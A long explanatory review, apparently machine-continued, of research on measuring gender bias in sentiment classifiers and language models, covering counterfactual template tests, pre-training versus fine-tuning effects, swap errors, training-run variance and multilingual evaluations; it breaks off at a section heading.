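The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes the corpus as one of the earliest made specifically to look for racial and gender disparities in language technology. Other researchers have adapted it to Spanish and Arabic in *Mapping the Multilingual Margins* (2022). By 2026, the Jožef Stefan Institute had also adapted it to Slovenian as the *Slovenian Equity Evaluation Corpus EEC-SL 1.0*.

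The original sentences are also still in use. In *BTC-SAM*, Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025) ran them through 14 popular, publicly available classifiers and counted the gender pairs in which the two versions got different labels or scores more than 0.2 apart. The share ranged from 1.3% to 24.6%, with a median of about 7%. The highest figure belongs to a classifier built for tweets about finance, whose training data probably contained few sentences about relatives. These counts don't record which gender scored higher, so they can't be converted into a mean polarity difference.

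Kardkovács and colleagues also say that the corpus's main weakness is how little language it covers, with 135 distinct words and about seven words per sentence. The test sentences they generated with a language model have 5,693 distinct words and average 22 words in length. Even slight rewordings of a sentence can change the result. Their own figures for gender hardly support their claim that the different test sets largely agree on which classifiers are more prone to bias. The finance classifier, the worst of the 14 on the Equity Evaluation Corpus, had the fourth-lowest share on the generated sentences, and the rank correlation between the two sets of results is about 0.4.

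In *No LLM is Free From Bias*, Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025) had four small language models rate the intensity of emotion in the corpus's sentences from 1 to 100. Llama 3.1 8B scored sentences about men lower on all four emotions, by 0.9 to 3.3 points. The largest gap, on fear, is about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. A typical 2018 entry had a smaller gap, only about 0.02 even among the sentence pairs in which the same gender scored higher.

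Kumar and colleagues write that all four models rated women slightly higher, but in their table the smallest model, TinyLlama, rated men higher on anger, fear and sadness. Its gap on anger was 3.5 points, and about two thirds of that came from the word "displeasing". Sentences with that word averaged 67 when they were about men and 43 when they were about women. The models also sampled their answers at random, so a gap that depends mostly on one word may well be noise.

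## Does the difference come from the task's training data or from the pre-trained model?

Both can contribute, and experiments on sentiment classifiers have not cleanly separated their effects. Classifiers built on different pre-trained models vary a lot in how much a gender swap changes their scores. Changing the labelled training texts can also shift the mean polarity difference, sometimes almost to zero.

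### A first clue from film reviews

Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi (2019), in *Good Secretaries, Bad Truck Drivers?*, wrote 800 sentences that each state a person's job without expressing a feeling, such as "This woman is a pilot". They combined 20 pairs of male and female nouns with 20 professions, from truck driver to nurse, to make 400 counterfactual pairs.

Researchers trained three classifiers on the same labelled phrases from film reviews: a word-count model, a BiLSTM (an older type of neural network that takes word order into account) and a fine-tuned BERT.

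| Classifier | Accuracy | Mean polarity difference |
|---|---|---|
| Word-count model | 82.7% | −0.035 |
| BiLSTM | 84.1% | −0.077 |
| BERT | 93.0% | +0.040 |

In the training data, 59.9% of the 601 sentences with a female noun were labelled positive, compared with 53.5% of the 1,182 with a male noun. The word-count model and the BiLSTM also rated sentences about women as more positive. BERT was trained on the same labels but rated sentences about men as more positive. Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi suggest pre-training as one possible reason, but leave testing this to future work.

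The BiLSTM also had some pre-training, which makes the contrast less clear-cut. It represented each word by a GloVe vector, a list of numbers that reflects how people use the word in a large collection of general text. Even so, it favoured women more strongly than the word-count model did.

BERT's result also depends heavily on a few words. The pair "spinster" and "bachelor" had a difference of +0.404, which contributes 0.404 / 20 ≈ 0.020 to the average over 20 noun pairs, half of BERT's total. The other 19 pairs average about +0.021. When Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi replaced the profession with "person", BERT's difference changed to −0.039, the same direction as in the training data. This check had only 20 pairs, but it suggests that BERT did not score men higher in general. The difference depended on the job, with men's largest advantage for "flight attendant" (+0.132) and women's for "pilot".

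Pre-training did seem to keep BERT from learning one spurious association in the labelled data. The training set includes many favourable reviews of the 2002 film *Secretary*, so both simpler classifiers ranked "secretary" among the most positive professions, but BERT did not.

### Sixty-three results from IMDb reviews

Jentzsch and Turan tried to separate the effect of the training data from that of the pre-trained model by varying both. They fine-tuned each of seven public pre-trained models seven times, once on IMDb reviews with their gendered words left in, three times on reviews with gendered words removed, and three times on balanced data. Each set of three had one version for each of three term lists (5, 17 or 341 pairs). This produced 49 classifiers, but they report 63 results because they measured the seven classifiers trained on unaltered gendered words with all three lists.

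If classifiers learn the bias from the labelled reviews, removing or balancing the gendered words in those reviews should reduce it. If the bias comes from pre-training, it should remain after these changes and vary with the choice of pre-trained model.

Of the 63 differences, 57 were highly significant, with 41 favouring the male versions and 16 favouring the female ones. Most were small. The table gives the results for the longest list, excluding reviews whose two versions got the same score.

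| Pre-trained model | Mean absolute difference, untouched | Mean polarity difference, untouched | Words removed | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.0047 | +0.0016 | +0.0008 | −0.0003 |
| BERT base | 0.0056 | +0.0035 | +0.0041 | +0.0005 |
| BERT large | 0.0082 | +0.0009 | +0.0042 | +0.0015 |
| RoBERTa base | 0.0036 | +0.0020 | +0.0010 | 0.0000 |
| RoBERTa large | 0.0044 | +0.0023 | +0.0021 | +0.0018 |
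| ALBERT base | 0.0089 | −0.0023 | +0.0009 | −0.0014 |
| ALBERT large | 0.0172 | +0.0137 | −0.0032 | +0.0034 |

Jentzsch and Turan conclude that the bias more likely comes from the pre-trained models than from the film reviews. The mean absolute difference supports this, because it varies much more between models than between treatments of the reviews. The models' averages over their nine results range from 0.0028 for RoBERTa base to 0.0095 for ALBERT large, which is more than three times as high. The average over all models and lists is 0.0059 with untouched reviews, 0.0050 with words removed and 0.0049 with balanced data.

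They also report that larger models are more biased. When trained on the unaltered reviews, BERT large had bigger absolute differences than BERT base on every list, and ALBERT large had bigger ones than ALBERT base. RoBERTa's two sizes tied on pronouns, at 0.0024. When trained on balanced data, ALBERT base had bigger differences than ALBERT large on two of the three lists.

Size does not explain the gaps between families of models either. ALBERT base has 11 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and BERT large has 340 million, but with untouched reviews, ALBERT base had the larger absolute difference on all three lists. The paper's statement that DistilBERT's biases are about half as large as BERT's roughly fits the signed differences on the two longer lists. It does not fit the absolute differences, which are only 5% to 16% smaller for DistilBERT than for BERT base.

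The mean absolute difference was larger for longer term lists, as expected, since a longer list changes more words in each review. With untouched reviews, it averaged 0.0035 for the pronouns, 0.0066 for the 17 pairs and 0.0075 for the 341 pairs.

### What balancing did

Jentzsch and Turan's signed differences suggest that balancing the gendered words had a considerable effect, although they concluded that it did not. Across the 21 combinations of a model and a term list, the median size of the mean polarity difference was 0.0016 with the original reviews, 0.0020 with gendered words removed and 0.0008 with balanced data. Balancing moved the difference closer to zero in 15 of the 21 cases.

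Balancing reduced the differences most clearly for RoBERTa base, from 0.0016, 0.0016 and 0.0020 on the three lists to −0.0002, 0.0002 and 0.0000. BERT base changed almost as much, from 0.0013, 0.0015 and 0.0035 to values no larger than 0.0005. For DistilBERT, BERT large and ALBERT base, balancing helped on only one of the three lists.

Balancing mostly evened out the classifiers' reactions instead of weakening them. With the longest list, RoBERTa base's pro-male part fell from 0.0028 to about 0.0014, while its pro-female part rose from 0.0008 to about 0.0014. Without ALBERT large, the mean absolute difference averaged 0.0046 with untouched reviews and 0.0045 with balanced data, though it fell by about a tenth when reviews with no difference were counted. Balancing would therefore help a developer who wants the average film score to be fair to both genders, but would do little for one who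 wants each review to get the same score in both versions.

Removal and balancing also test different things. A classifier that never sees "he" or "she" in fine-tuning learns nothing directly about these words there, so any difference it shows must come from pre-training or from related words left in the reviews, such as names. Balanced data contain each review once with "he" and once with "she", both with the same label, which trains the classifier to ignore the swap. A bias could therefore begin in pre-training, survive removal and disappear after balancing. BERT base fits this pattern on pronouns, with a difference of 0.0013 with untouched reviews, 0.0031 after removal and 0.0000 after balancing.

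Balancing also doubled the training set from 25,000 to 50,000 texts, and Jentzsch and Turan note that this could account for some of the changes. The comparison would have been fairer if the other classifiers had been trained on two copies of each unmodified review.

Removing gendered words from the reviews reversed the direction of the difference in seven of the 21 cases. ALBERT large, for example, went from +0.0130 to −0.0032 with the 17-pair list. If pre-training alone determined the difference, removing the words should have left it roughly the same. Either the gendered words in the reviews mattered, or the result can change a lot from one training run to the next.

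Jentzsch and Turan appear to have used one training run per condition, so their figures can't distinguish between these explanations. The closest they came to repeating a run was a side experiment on batch size, the number of texts a model processes before each update. They retrained classifiers in 21 conditions with three batch sizes and saw no sign that the biases differed, but they give no figures. For RoBERTa base, the three balanced results come from separate runs and are all close to zero, so chance is a less likely explanation. But the three untouched results all come from a single run.

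### Other differences between the seven models

Even if the choice of pre-trained model matters, the pre-training text may not be the reason. Jentzsch and Turan write that their seven models learned from similar data, a collection of books and the English Wikipedia. This is wrong for RoBERTa. The paper that introduced the model, *RoBERTa* (2019), lists five sources with more than 160 gigabytes of text, of which the books and Wikipedia make up only 16. The rest is news, web pages and story-like text. Comparing BERT with RoBERTa therefore mixes the effect of the text with the effects of the models' other differences.

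BERT base and BERT large were pre-trained on the same text, but their mean polarity differences had opposite signs. With unmodified reviews and the pronoun list, the difference was +0.0013 for BERT base and −0.0016 for BERT large. The pre-training text can't explain that gap, so it must come from the models' size, the details of their training or chance.

The classifiers were also fairly inaccurate. The paper's main text gives accuracies of 77% to 84%, but the appendix shows a range of 69.3% to 83.6%. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020) cites a published accuracy of 97.42% on IMDb reviews, although that system had used the test reviews to train its word vectors. Jentzsch and Turan's worst classifier, ALBERT base with untouched reviews, recognised 93% of the positive reviews, but only 63% of the reviews it labelled positive were positive.

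Less accurate classifiers tended to have larger absolute differences, with a correlation of −0.48 across the 63 results. Much of this correlation comes from ALBERT. Its 18 results have an average mean absolute difference of 0.0085, compared with 0.0040 for the other 45, and none of its classifiers was more than 78.4% accurate. ALBERT may have learned more about gender in pre-training, or it may have adapted badly to the film reviews. In the 2018 competition, too, many inaccurate systems' scores changed a lot when the gender was swapped, without consistently favouring one gender. Differences in confidence could also contribute, but the paper doesn't report how the scores were distributed.

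Jentzsch and Turan's results therefore support a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. The choice of pre-trained model affected how much the scores changed, though it is unclear why, and balanced fine-tuning data often reduced the average preference for one gender.

### Opposing evidence from two other tasks

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) came to almost the opposite conclusion in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa base to guess people's occupations from online biographies and to detect toxic comments. They altered this one model rather than comparing several public ones. They added random noise to the word representations in some versions, used a published method to weaken gender associations in others, and started a third group from random values without pre-training.

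Changes to the pre-trained model had little effect on the gender gaps in the biography task. The classifier correctly identified male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones, no matter how strongly the researchers corrected the pre-trained model. They inferred gender from the pronouns in each biography and removed those pronouns before training. Without pre-training, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.4%, but the gender gaps across 28 occupations correlated at 0.93 with those of the normal model.

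Steed and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each source contributed to the ratio between the share of women in an occupation whom the classifier correctly identified and the same share for men. A 10% rise in the prevalence of women's biographies in the fine-tuning data was associated with a 6.5% rise in this ratio. A large change in the pre-trained model's gender association, about the size of the change after the correction for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

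The gap between the two sources was smaller for toxic comments, where the outcome was how often the classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments that mention a group. A 10% rise in the prevalence of toxic mentions in the fine-tuning data went with 6.3% more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the pre-trained model's negative associations with the group went with 3.7% more.

Even so, a developer may not be able to remove the bias by adjusting a few counts in the training data. When Steed and colleagues equalized the numbers of men's and women's biographies in each occupation, the gaps hardly changed. Removing the names of groups from the toxicity data helped only when they removed every mention and the model had no pre-training. The normal pre-trained model labelled the word "gay" on its own as toxic, and they suspect that it would do so even if the word never appeared in the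 fine-tuning data. Similarly, Jentzsch and Turan found that a gender difference usually remains after gendered words are removed from the reviews.

Equalizing the number of biographies of men and women did not fix the bias, but this is compatible with the effect of balanced data on film reviews. Steed and colleagues discarded biographies of the more common gender until the counts matched, so the classifier was never trained on male and female versions of the same biography with the same label.

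Steed and colleagues' conclusion about fine-tuning data may also apply less to sentiment. In the biographies, gender is strongly linked to the correct occupation, since most nurses are women and most surgeons are men. In Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi's film reviews, the average labels for the two genders differed by only 0.064, so a model had a much weaker link to learn during fine-tuning. Steed and colleagues also measured error rates rather than score differences within counterfactual pairs.

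### Later tests

The closest later test on sentiment is in Bengali. In *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, Das, Guha and Semaan (2025) fine-tuned two pre-trained models on each of 19 labelled data sets. The models were mBERT, which covers 104 languages, and BanglaBERT, which specialises in Bengali. Of the 38 resulting classifiers, 23 scored sentences about men higher, nine scored sentences about women higher, and six showed no consistent difference.

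If the labelled data determined the direction of the bias, both models should show bias in the same direction after training on the same data set. This table counts the 19 data sets by the outcome for each model.

| | BanglaBERT: men higher | BanglaBERT: women higher | BanglaBERT: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT: men higher | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| mBERT: women higher | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| mBERT: neither | 1 | 1 | 0 |

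Both models had a clear direction on 13 data sets, and they agreed on nine of these. This is weak evidence that the data determines the direction, because each model favoured men on ten of the 13, and two unrelated sets of results with that lean would agree on about 8.4 data sets by chance. The choice of pre-trained model didn't predict the direction either, since mBERT favoured men on 12 of the 19 data sets and BanglaBERT on 11.

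Das and colleagues conclude that biases often arise from the combination of a pre-trained model and a data set. But random variation between training runs would produce the same pattern, and they appear to have trained each combination only once.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned each of two pre-trained language models on each of two sets of instructions, with three runs per combination. Models with the same pre-training had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data.

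The grouping was weak, though. On a measure where 1 means perfectly separate groups and about 0 means no grouping, the models scored 0.104 when grouped by pre-training and 0.028 when grouped by fine-tuning data. The two pre-trained models also differ in architecture and size, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of the pre-training text. A better test for sentiment would use several models that differ only in their pre-training text, fine-tune each on several labelled data sets, and repeat every run.

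Large language models that classify text from an instruction alone have no fine-tuning data for the task. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, studied how four such models link "he" and "she" to occupations. For each of 40 occupations, they measured gender bias in the model's plain continuation of a text and in its answers to explicit questions. The two measurements correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. The correlation stayed at 0.90 or higher when the researchers varied the examples in the prompt, including examples that went against the stereotypes. They do not claim that one bias causes the other, but a model's existing gender associations will probably persist if a user relies on prompts alone.

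Studies also disagree on whether correcting a model before fine-tuning makes the final classifier fairer. Steed and colleagues found little benefit, whereas *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) had reported that such corrections can carry over to later tasks, including toxicity detection and occupation prediction. *From Global to Local* (2025) tested image-text models and found pre-training bias largely irrelevant after adaptation.

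In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained three language models to give "women" and "men" more equal probabilities as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. The models' later predictions about credit, employment and income were fairer in most settings, and combining this training with balanced data made them fairer still.

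Some of the disagreement may come from how bias was measured. Sivakumar and colleagues point out that earlier studies used one measure of bias for the pre-trained model and a different one for the finished classifier. A low correlation between the two measures could mean that the bias did not carry over, or that they capture different things.

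## How much does the result depend on wording, word lists and the training run?

Wording, word lists and the training run can each change the result. Rewording a template sentence can remove a significant gender difference, errors in swapping words can look like gender bias, and two training runs can produce equally accurate classifiers that differ in bias. Many published differences are only a few thousandths of the scale, so small disturbances are enough to change them.

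### Rewording the template sentences

To test whether wording matters, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, took the seven templates with an emotion word from the Equity Evaluation Corpus and reworded them in 40 ways. They changed the tense, punctuation or word order, or used synonyms. For example, "The situation makes her feel angry" became "She is feeling angry due to the situation". They kept only the rewordings that a majority of a small group of experts approved.

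The classifier was a single RoBERTa base model, fine-tuned on the valence tweets from the 2018 competition. The table shows the paired t-test results for each original template and for its rewordings.

| Original template | Original result | Rewordings: men higher | Women higher | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X feels … | Men higher | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| X found himself/herself in a … situation | Men higher | 3 | 1 | 3 |
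| X made me feel … | Men higher | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| X told us all about the recent … events | Men higher | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| The conversation with X was … | Men higher | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The situation makes X feel … | Men higher | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| I made X feel … | No significant difference | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Thirteen of the 40 rewordings changed the conclusion. In nine cases a significant preference for men disappeared, in one it reversed, and in three a preference for men appeared where the original wording had shown none.

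The direction of the classifier's scores was more stable than the count of 13 suggests. It scored men higher in 28 of the 40 rewordings and women higher in only one. A tiny change in the mean can also turn a significant result into a nonsignificant one, and the paper doesn't give the means for sentiment. Some rewordings change the meaning slightly. For example, hearing about events from someone is not quite the same as knowing about them "because of" that person.

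Wording had a larger effect in a fill-in-the-blank test, where the original measurement used one template. When the template used "is", RoBERTa associated about 22% of positive traits more strongly with men. The share rose to 67% with "was" and fell to 6% with "can be described as".

Seshadri and colleagues advise researchers to use handcrafted test sets where suitable ones exist, and otherwise to write larger and more varied sets of templates. They also want people to be more involved in making the tests.

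Later studies of language models have found similar effects. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) detected gender bias in BERT large with one type of template but not with another. Cutting the word list from 94 gendered pairs to seven changed the results only slightly. By contrast, the absolute differences that Jentzsch and Turan measured in full reviews grew with the length of the list.

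*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) measured how far apart language models' internal representations of different demographic groups are. Replacing template sentences with more natural paraphrases roughly halved the separation, although the groups remained almost perfectly distinguishable. Sentiment scores may not change by the same factor, but the result is a reason to be careful with effect sizes from template sentences.

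With a language model, some of the apparent effect of wording is random variation. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), models had to agree or disagree with statements, and 17.1% of their answers changed at least once across five equivalent wordings. In a matched comparison, answers differed 7.0% of the time between two different wordings and 4.2% of the time between two identical requests.

### Errors in the swap

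Swapping gendered words in real texts avoids the narrowness of templates, but the swaps can introduce errors. *Studying the impacts of pre-training using ChatGPT generated text on downstream tasks* (Anand, 2023) uses Jentzsch and Turan's gendered terms and prints all versions of one IMDb review, about a 1917 film starring Mary Pickford. These are some of the changes.

| Original | Male version | Female version |
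|---|---|---|
| a young girl | a young bloke | a young girl |
| her father dies | his father dies | her mother dies |
| just for her plucky young woman | just for his plucky young man | just for her plucky young woman |
| married to his brother owen moore | married to his brother owen moore | married to her sister owen moore |
| couldn't spot her either | couldn't spot his either | couldn't spot her either |

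A program that always replaces "her" with "his" makes a mistake whenever "her" is an object, turning "couldn't spot her either" into the ungrammatical "couldn't spot his either". Replacing male pronouns with female ones rarely causes this problem, because both "him" and "his" normally become "her". The main exception is "his" standing alone, as in "that coat is his", which should become "hers".

The missing punctuation makes another error hard to notice. The reviewer presumably ended one sentence with "just for her" and began the next with "Plucky young woman", so the correct male version would be "just for him". Without the full stop, even a program that checks the next word would probably choose "his".

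Because these errors occur mostly in male versions, they don't cancel out in the average. Suppose 30% of the male versions contain one, and each lowers the polarity score by 0.005. The mean polarity difference would fall by 0.0015, almost as much as the typical difference Jentzsch and Turan measured with untouched reviews. The errors could also raise it, if the classifier gives broken phrases higher scores. A researcher could measure the effect by correcting the pronouns and scoring the reviews again.

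Swapping errors could also make balanced training data seem more effective than it is. If the balanced reviews contain the same broken phrases, with the same labels as the correct ones, the classifier learns to ignore the bad grammar along with the gender. Its mean polarity difference may then shrink even if its response to correctly swapped text hardly changes.

Some replacements are grammatical but change more than gender. "Bloke" is British slang and "girl" is not, and a girl is usually younger than a bloke. Similarly, Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi's test pairs "bachelor" with "spinster", which can be an insult. If a classifier reacts to slang, age or an insult, it will appear to react to gender.

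Names also cause errors. The program left "Owen Moore" unchanged, so the female version says Pickford was married to someone's sister named Owen. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports a hand check of 500 sentences from a word-swapping program. Twenty-two of them (4.4%) were wrong, mostly because a name no longer matched its pronoun. If errors were equally likely in every sentence, about 36% of ten-sentence reviews would contain at least one.

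Plots can also stop making sense because each version of a review has only one gender. A husband and wife, for example, become two husbands in one version and two wives in the other. The test then compares a male same-sex couple with a female one, and a classifier may treat the two couples differently for reasons unrelated to how it treats men and women in general.

### More accurate swaps

People make mistakes in this task too. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022), where human workers rewrote texts, the most common error was failing to change every mention of the same person. In an early attempt with a language model, described in *Will the Prince Get True Love's Kiss?* (2023), the model often left "father" unswapped in fairy tales. When another program had split "didn't" in two, the model also treated "didn" as a gendered word and changed it to "dida".

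*Matriarchy Classics* (Draelos, 2026) describes a program, developed over six years, that swaps the genders in whole novels. It has over 930 word mappings, with separate entries for plurals and possessives, and a person chooses new names for the characters. For ambiguous pronouns, a language model picks from the permitted options but can't edit the sentence. Asking a chatbot to do the whole job was less reliable. In July 2026, ChatGPT changed the gender of a dog in the opening chapter of *The Great Gatsby* but not that of a "Finnish woman" who cooks breakfast.

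Even this program's output needed corrections, in 42 of the 3,407 sentences in *Gatsby* (1.2%) by Draelos's count. One was "David put his arm through her abruptly", where "her" should have been "hers". Some edits were matters of judgement, such as moving a spot of shaving lather from a man's cheek to a woman's ankle. Pregnancies stayed in the text, so men in the swapped novels have babies. This suits a literary experiment, but such a passage and its original make a poor counterfactual pair, because the swap makes the event very unusual as well as changing the gender.

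In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite 11,270 posts about personal conflicts. Human raters gave a sample of the rewrites 4.2 out of 5 for naturalness. In an audit of 50 rewrites, the other person in the conflict always had the intended gender, but the narrator did in only 92%. The narrator's gender is probably harder to change because narrators call themselves "I". When a rewrite fails to change the gender, the two versions are too similar and the measured difference shrinks towards zero.

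A correct swap may still change the right answer. To handle this, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, label each of about 2,500 prompt pairs by whether race or gender matters for a correct response, then train a model to treat the two versions alike only where it doesn't matter. A sentiment test could use similar labels to exclude texts like the one about the first woman to win a prize.

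### Test cases from natural text

Sobhani and Delany (2024), in *Towards Fairer NLP Models*, avoid swapping. Their program searches a data set for texts that mention a man or a woman, using gendered terms and nine grammatical patterns, such as a subject ("my mother") or a noun after a determiner ("that boy"). They then compare how often the classifier is right about each group. On six data sets with known genders, the program labeled between 82% and 99.6% of genders correctly.

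The method keeps the language realistic. For comparison, three hate speech classifiers were also tested on template sentences. Their accuracy was 69%, 73% and 79% on the templates, against 83%, 93% and 81% on real posts. The third did almost as well on the templates, but the first two did much worse, which suggests that the templates were unlike the posts those two had learned from.

The sentiment classifier was BERT, fine-tuned on part of a collection of two million tweets. It recognised practically the same share of positive tweets for both genders. For negative tweets, the male-minus-female difference was −0.009, meaning it recognised slightly more of those about women. The test sets had roughly 5,000 negative tweets for each gender, so this difference is only one or two standard errors from zero.

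Among tweets in Standard American English, the differences were larger, at −0.021 for positive tweets and +0.041 for negative ones. The classifier was better at recognising positive tweets about women and negative ones about men. Sobhani and Delany describe this as a difference between texts written by men and by women, but their patterns identify the gender of the person mentioned, not the author's.

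These are differences in error rates between separate sets of texts, so they can't replace a mean polarity difference. The method also misses people identified only by name. It could improve a paired test by finding short, natural sentences about one person. These are much easier to swap correctly than a whole film review.

### Repeating the training run

Even with a perfect set of pairs, the result applies only to the classifier that scored them. Training starts from random parameter values and usually presents the texts in random order. Many different parameter values fit the labelled texts about equally well, so if those texts contain little evidence about gender, how the model responds to a gender swap can depend on chance.

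Suppose changing "she" to "he" raises the log-odds by 0.1 in one training run and lowers them by 0.1 in another. For texts with scores near 0.5, the mean polarity difference is +0.025 in the first run and −0.025 in the second. If few scores lie near the cut-off (a density of 0.1), the swap changes only about 0.25% of labels in either run. Some of those changes correct a mistake and others cause one, so the two runs could have nearly the same accuracy.

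Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pre-trained BERT base 25 times on the same text, changing only the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They used each model in a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to. Their bias score was the correlation between the system's gender preferences for 60 occupations and the real proportions of men and women in those jobs. Accuracy was steady at 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points, but the correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Anyone who tested only one of these models could have concluded either that BERT is almost unbiased or that it closely follows occupational stereotypes.

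Fine-tuning alone can also cause large variation in measured bias. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) compared toxic-comment classifiers that differed only in the random seed, which determines the random choices in training. For one large model, a measure of accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, while the gap in error rates between groups ranged from 0.11 to 0.30.

More recent results are less dramatic for gender. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten pre-training runs of Pythia 410M, a small language model, each with a different seed. These runs came from the *PolyPythias* (2025) collection. They also tested 25 somewhat larger models, each pre-trained on a different mixture of text. The scores below are the percentage of cases in which a model preferred a gender stereotype to its opposite, so 50% is neutral.

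| Benchmark | Ten runs on the same text | 25 different mixtures of text |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 56.9–61.3% (standard deviation 1.3) | 55.0–66.6% (standard deviation 2.8) |
| StereoSet, gender | 62.8–67.5% (standard deviation 1.4) | 64.3–69.8% (standard deviation 1.7) |

All ten runs favoured stereotypes, so the direction of the bias was stable. But each mixture had only one run, so its score also includes random variation. If the larger models vary as much between runs as the small ones, randomness accounts for about a fifth of the variance between mixtures on CrowS-Pairs and about two thirds on StereoSet. When a study trains only one model on each of two texts, a difference between their scores could easily come from random variation between runs rather than from the texts.

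Yahia and colleagues found that the run closest to neutral on one benchmark was not the closest on the other, so developers can't solve the problem by picking the least biased run either. Averaging over runs works better. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned with three seeds and found that cognitive biases varied somewhat more across seeds than general test scores did, but that the average over seeds correlated strongly with the biases of the original fine-tuned models.

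Reward models, which score the answers of other language models during training, provide limited further evidence for the role of chance. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that, of 16 reward models, six favoured men, four favoured women and six showed no clear preference. The paper attributes gender preference largely to individual training runs, because the five models it examined most closely had partly overlapping training data but no common direction of preference. But those five were not repeated training runs of the same model, so differences in design or in the rest of the data could also explain the result.

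None of these experiments measured the mean polarity difference of a sentiment classifier. But Anand repeated the fine-tuning of sentiment classifiers on different halves of the film reviews, which gives some idea of how much this measure varies between runs.

### What a sound measurement needs

The number of training runs to test depends on the question. A company that wants to know how its own classifier treats men and women only has to test that classifier, since its customers won't use the models from other runs. Supporting a claim about a type of model or a pre-training text requires several runs, because the result may change from one run to the next.

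A rough formula for the standard error of a template test is

standard error ≈ √(r²/R + w²/W + s²/N)

where r, w and s are the standard deviations between runs, wordings and pairs, and R, W and N are the numbers of each. The formula assumes that these sources of variation are independent. Suppose r is 0.003, w is 0.004 and s is 0.027. With one run, one wording and 1,584 pairs, the standard error is about 0.005. A million pairs would leave it at 0.005, but ten runs and 16 wordings would reduce it to about 0.0015. A mean polarity difference of 0.004 would then be distinguishable from zero.

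Sellam and colleagues' method, the Multi-Bootstrap, needs no such formula. It randomly samples both the training runs and the test examples, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages gives an interval for the true value. When they compared two ways of reducing BERT's gender bias, the p-value was 0.005 if they resampled only the runs, 0.053 if they resampled only the examples, and 0.132 if they resampled both, so the difference could well have been chance.

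The gender swaps need a separate check, because adding runs or pairs doesn't remove an error that always affects the same gender's versions. A researcher can read a random sample and count the errors in male and female versions separately. If 200 male versions contain no errors, the true error rate for male versions is probably below 1.5%. Repeating the calculation without texts that contain an ambiguous "her" also helps.

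Each of the 25 BERT models took about four and a half days to pre-train on 16 of Google's specialised chips. Fine-tuning takes much less computing, and anyone can download the 25 pre-trained models and fine-tune a sentiment classifier on each.

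## What does pre-training on many languages do to the difference?

In experiments from 2023, pre-training on many languages often made the gender difference larger, most clearly in English and Japanese. Pre-training on a single language gave smaller differences than no pre-training. Both studies behind these results, led by Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, used BERT and related models, which newer models have since largely replaced.

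### Gender tests in four more languages

For *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues worked with native speakers to translate the template sentences of the Equity Evaluation Corpus into Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German. Word-for-word translation often doesn't work. In Spanish, many adjectives have to match the person's gender, so "He is angry" and "She is angry" become "Él está enfadado" and "Ella está enfadada", which differ in two words instead of one. Chinese uses reflexive pronouns differently from English, so the template "found himself/herself in a … situation" was translated without one. The researchers read 200 generated sentences per language, made corrections and checked again.

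The gender tests range from 2,880 items in English to 4,928 in Chinese. The paper calls these items pairs, but they are probably single sentences, because the English gender and race tests add up to 8,640 items, exactly the number of sentences in the original corpus. If they are single sentences, there are half as many pairs as the paper reports.

### Pre-training compared with none

For each language, the researchers used the same Amazon reviews to train two kinds of classifier, a word-count model and a BERT model pre-trained in that language. Both gave each sentence a label from 1 to 5. To reduce random variation, they trained every classifier five times and used the majority vote.

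The word-count models had the larger average differences in every language, for both gender and race. Classifiers often scored women higher than men. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest that a classifier may link men with violence and aggression as well as with competence, so stereotypes don't always lower women's scores. The paper shows its averages only in a chart, where the gender axis runs from about −0.4 to +0.1 label steps, or −0.1 to +0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1.

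The models also changed their labels in different ways. In the paper's printed examples, which are about race, the German word-count model often changed its label from "very positive" to "very negative" when a sentence mentioned a minority, while German BERT more often went from "neutral" to "negative". The paper reports the same trend in all languages. A likely reason is that a template sentence has few words, so a word-count model's label can depend on one or two of them. If the model also treats the five labels as unrelated categories, a small change can move a sentence from one end of the scale to the other.

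Pre-training may not fully explain the smaller differences. Unlike a word-count model, BERT takes word order into account, so the two would differ even without pre-training. BERT was also much more accurate. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues report F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 1, of 0.38 to 0.53 for the word-count models and 0.56 to 0.65 for BERT. A fairer comparison would be to train the same network from random starting values, as Steed and colleagues did for biographies.

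### The 3% band

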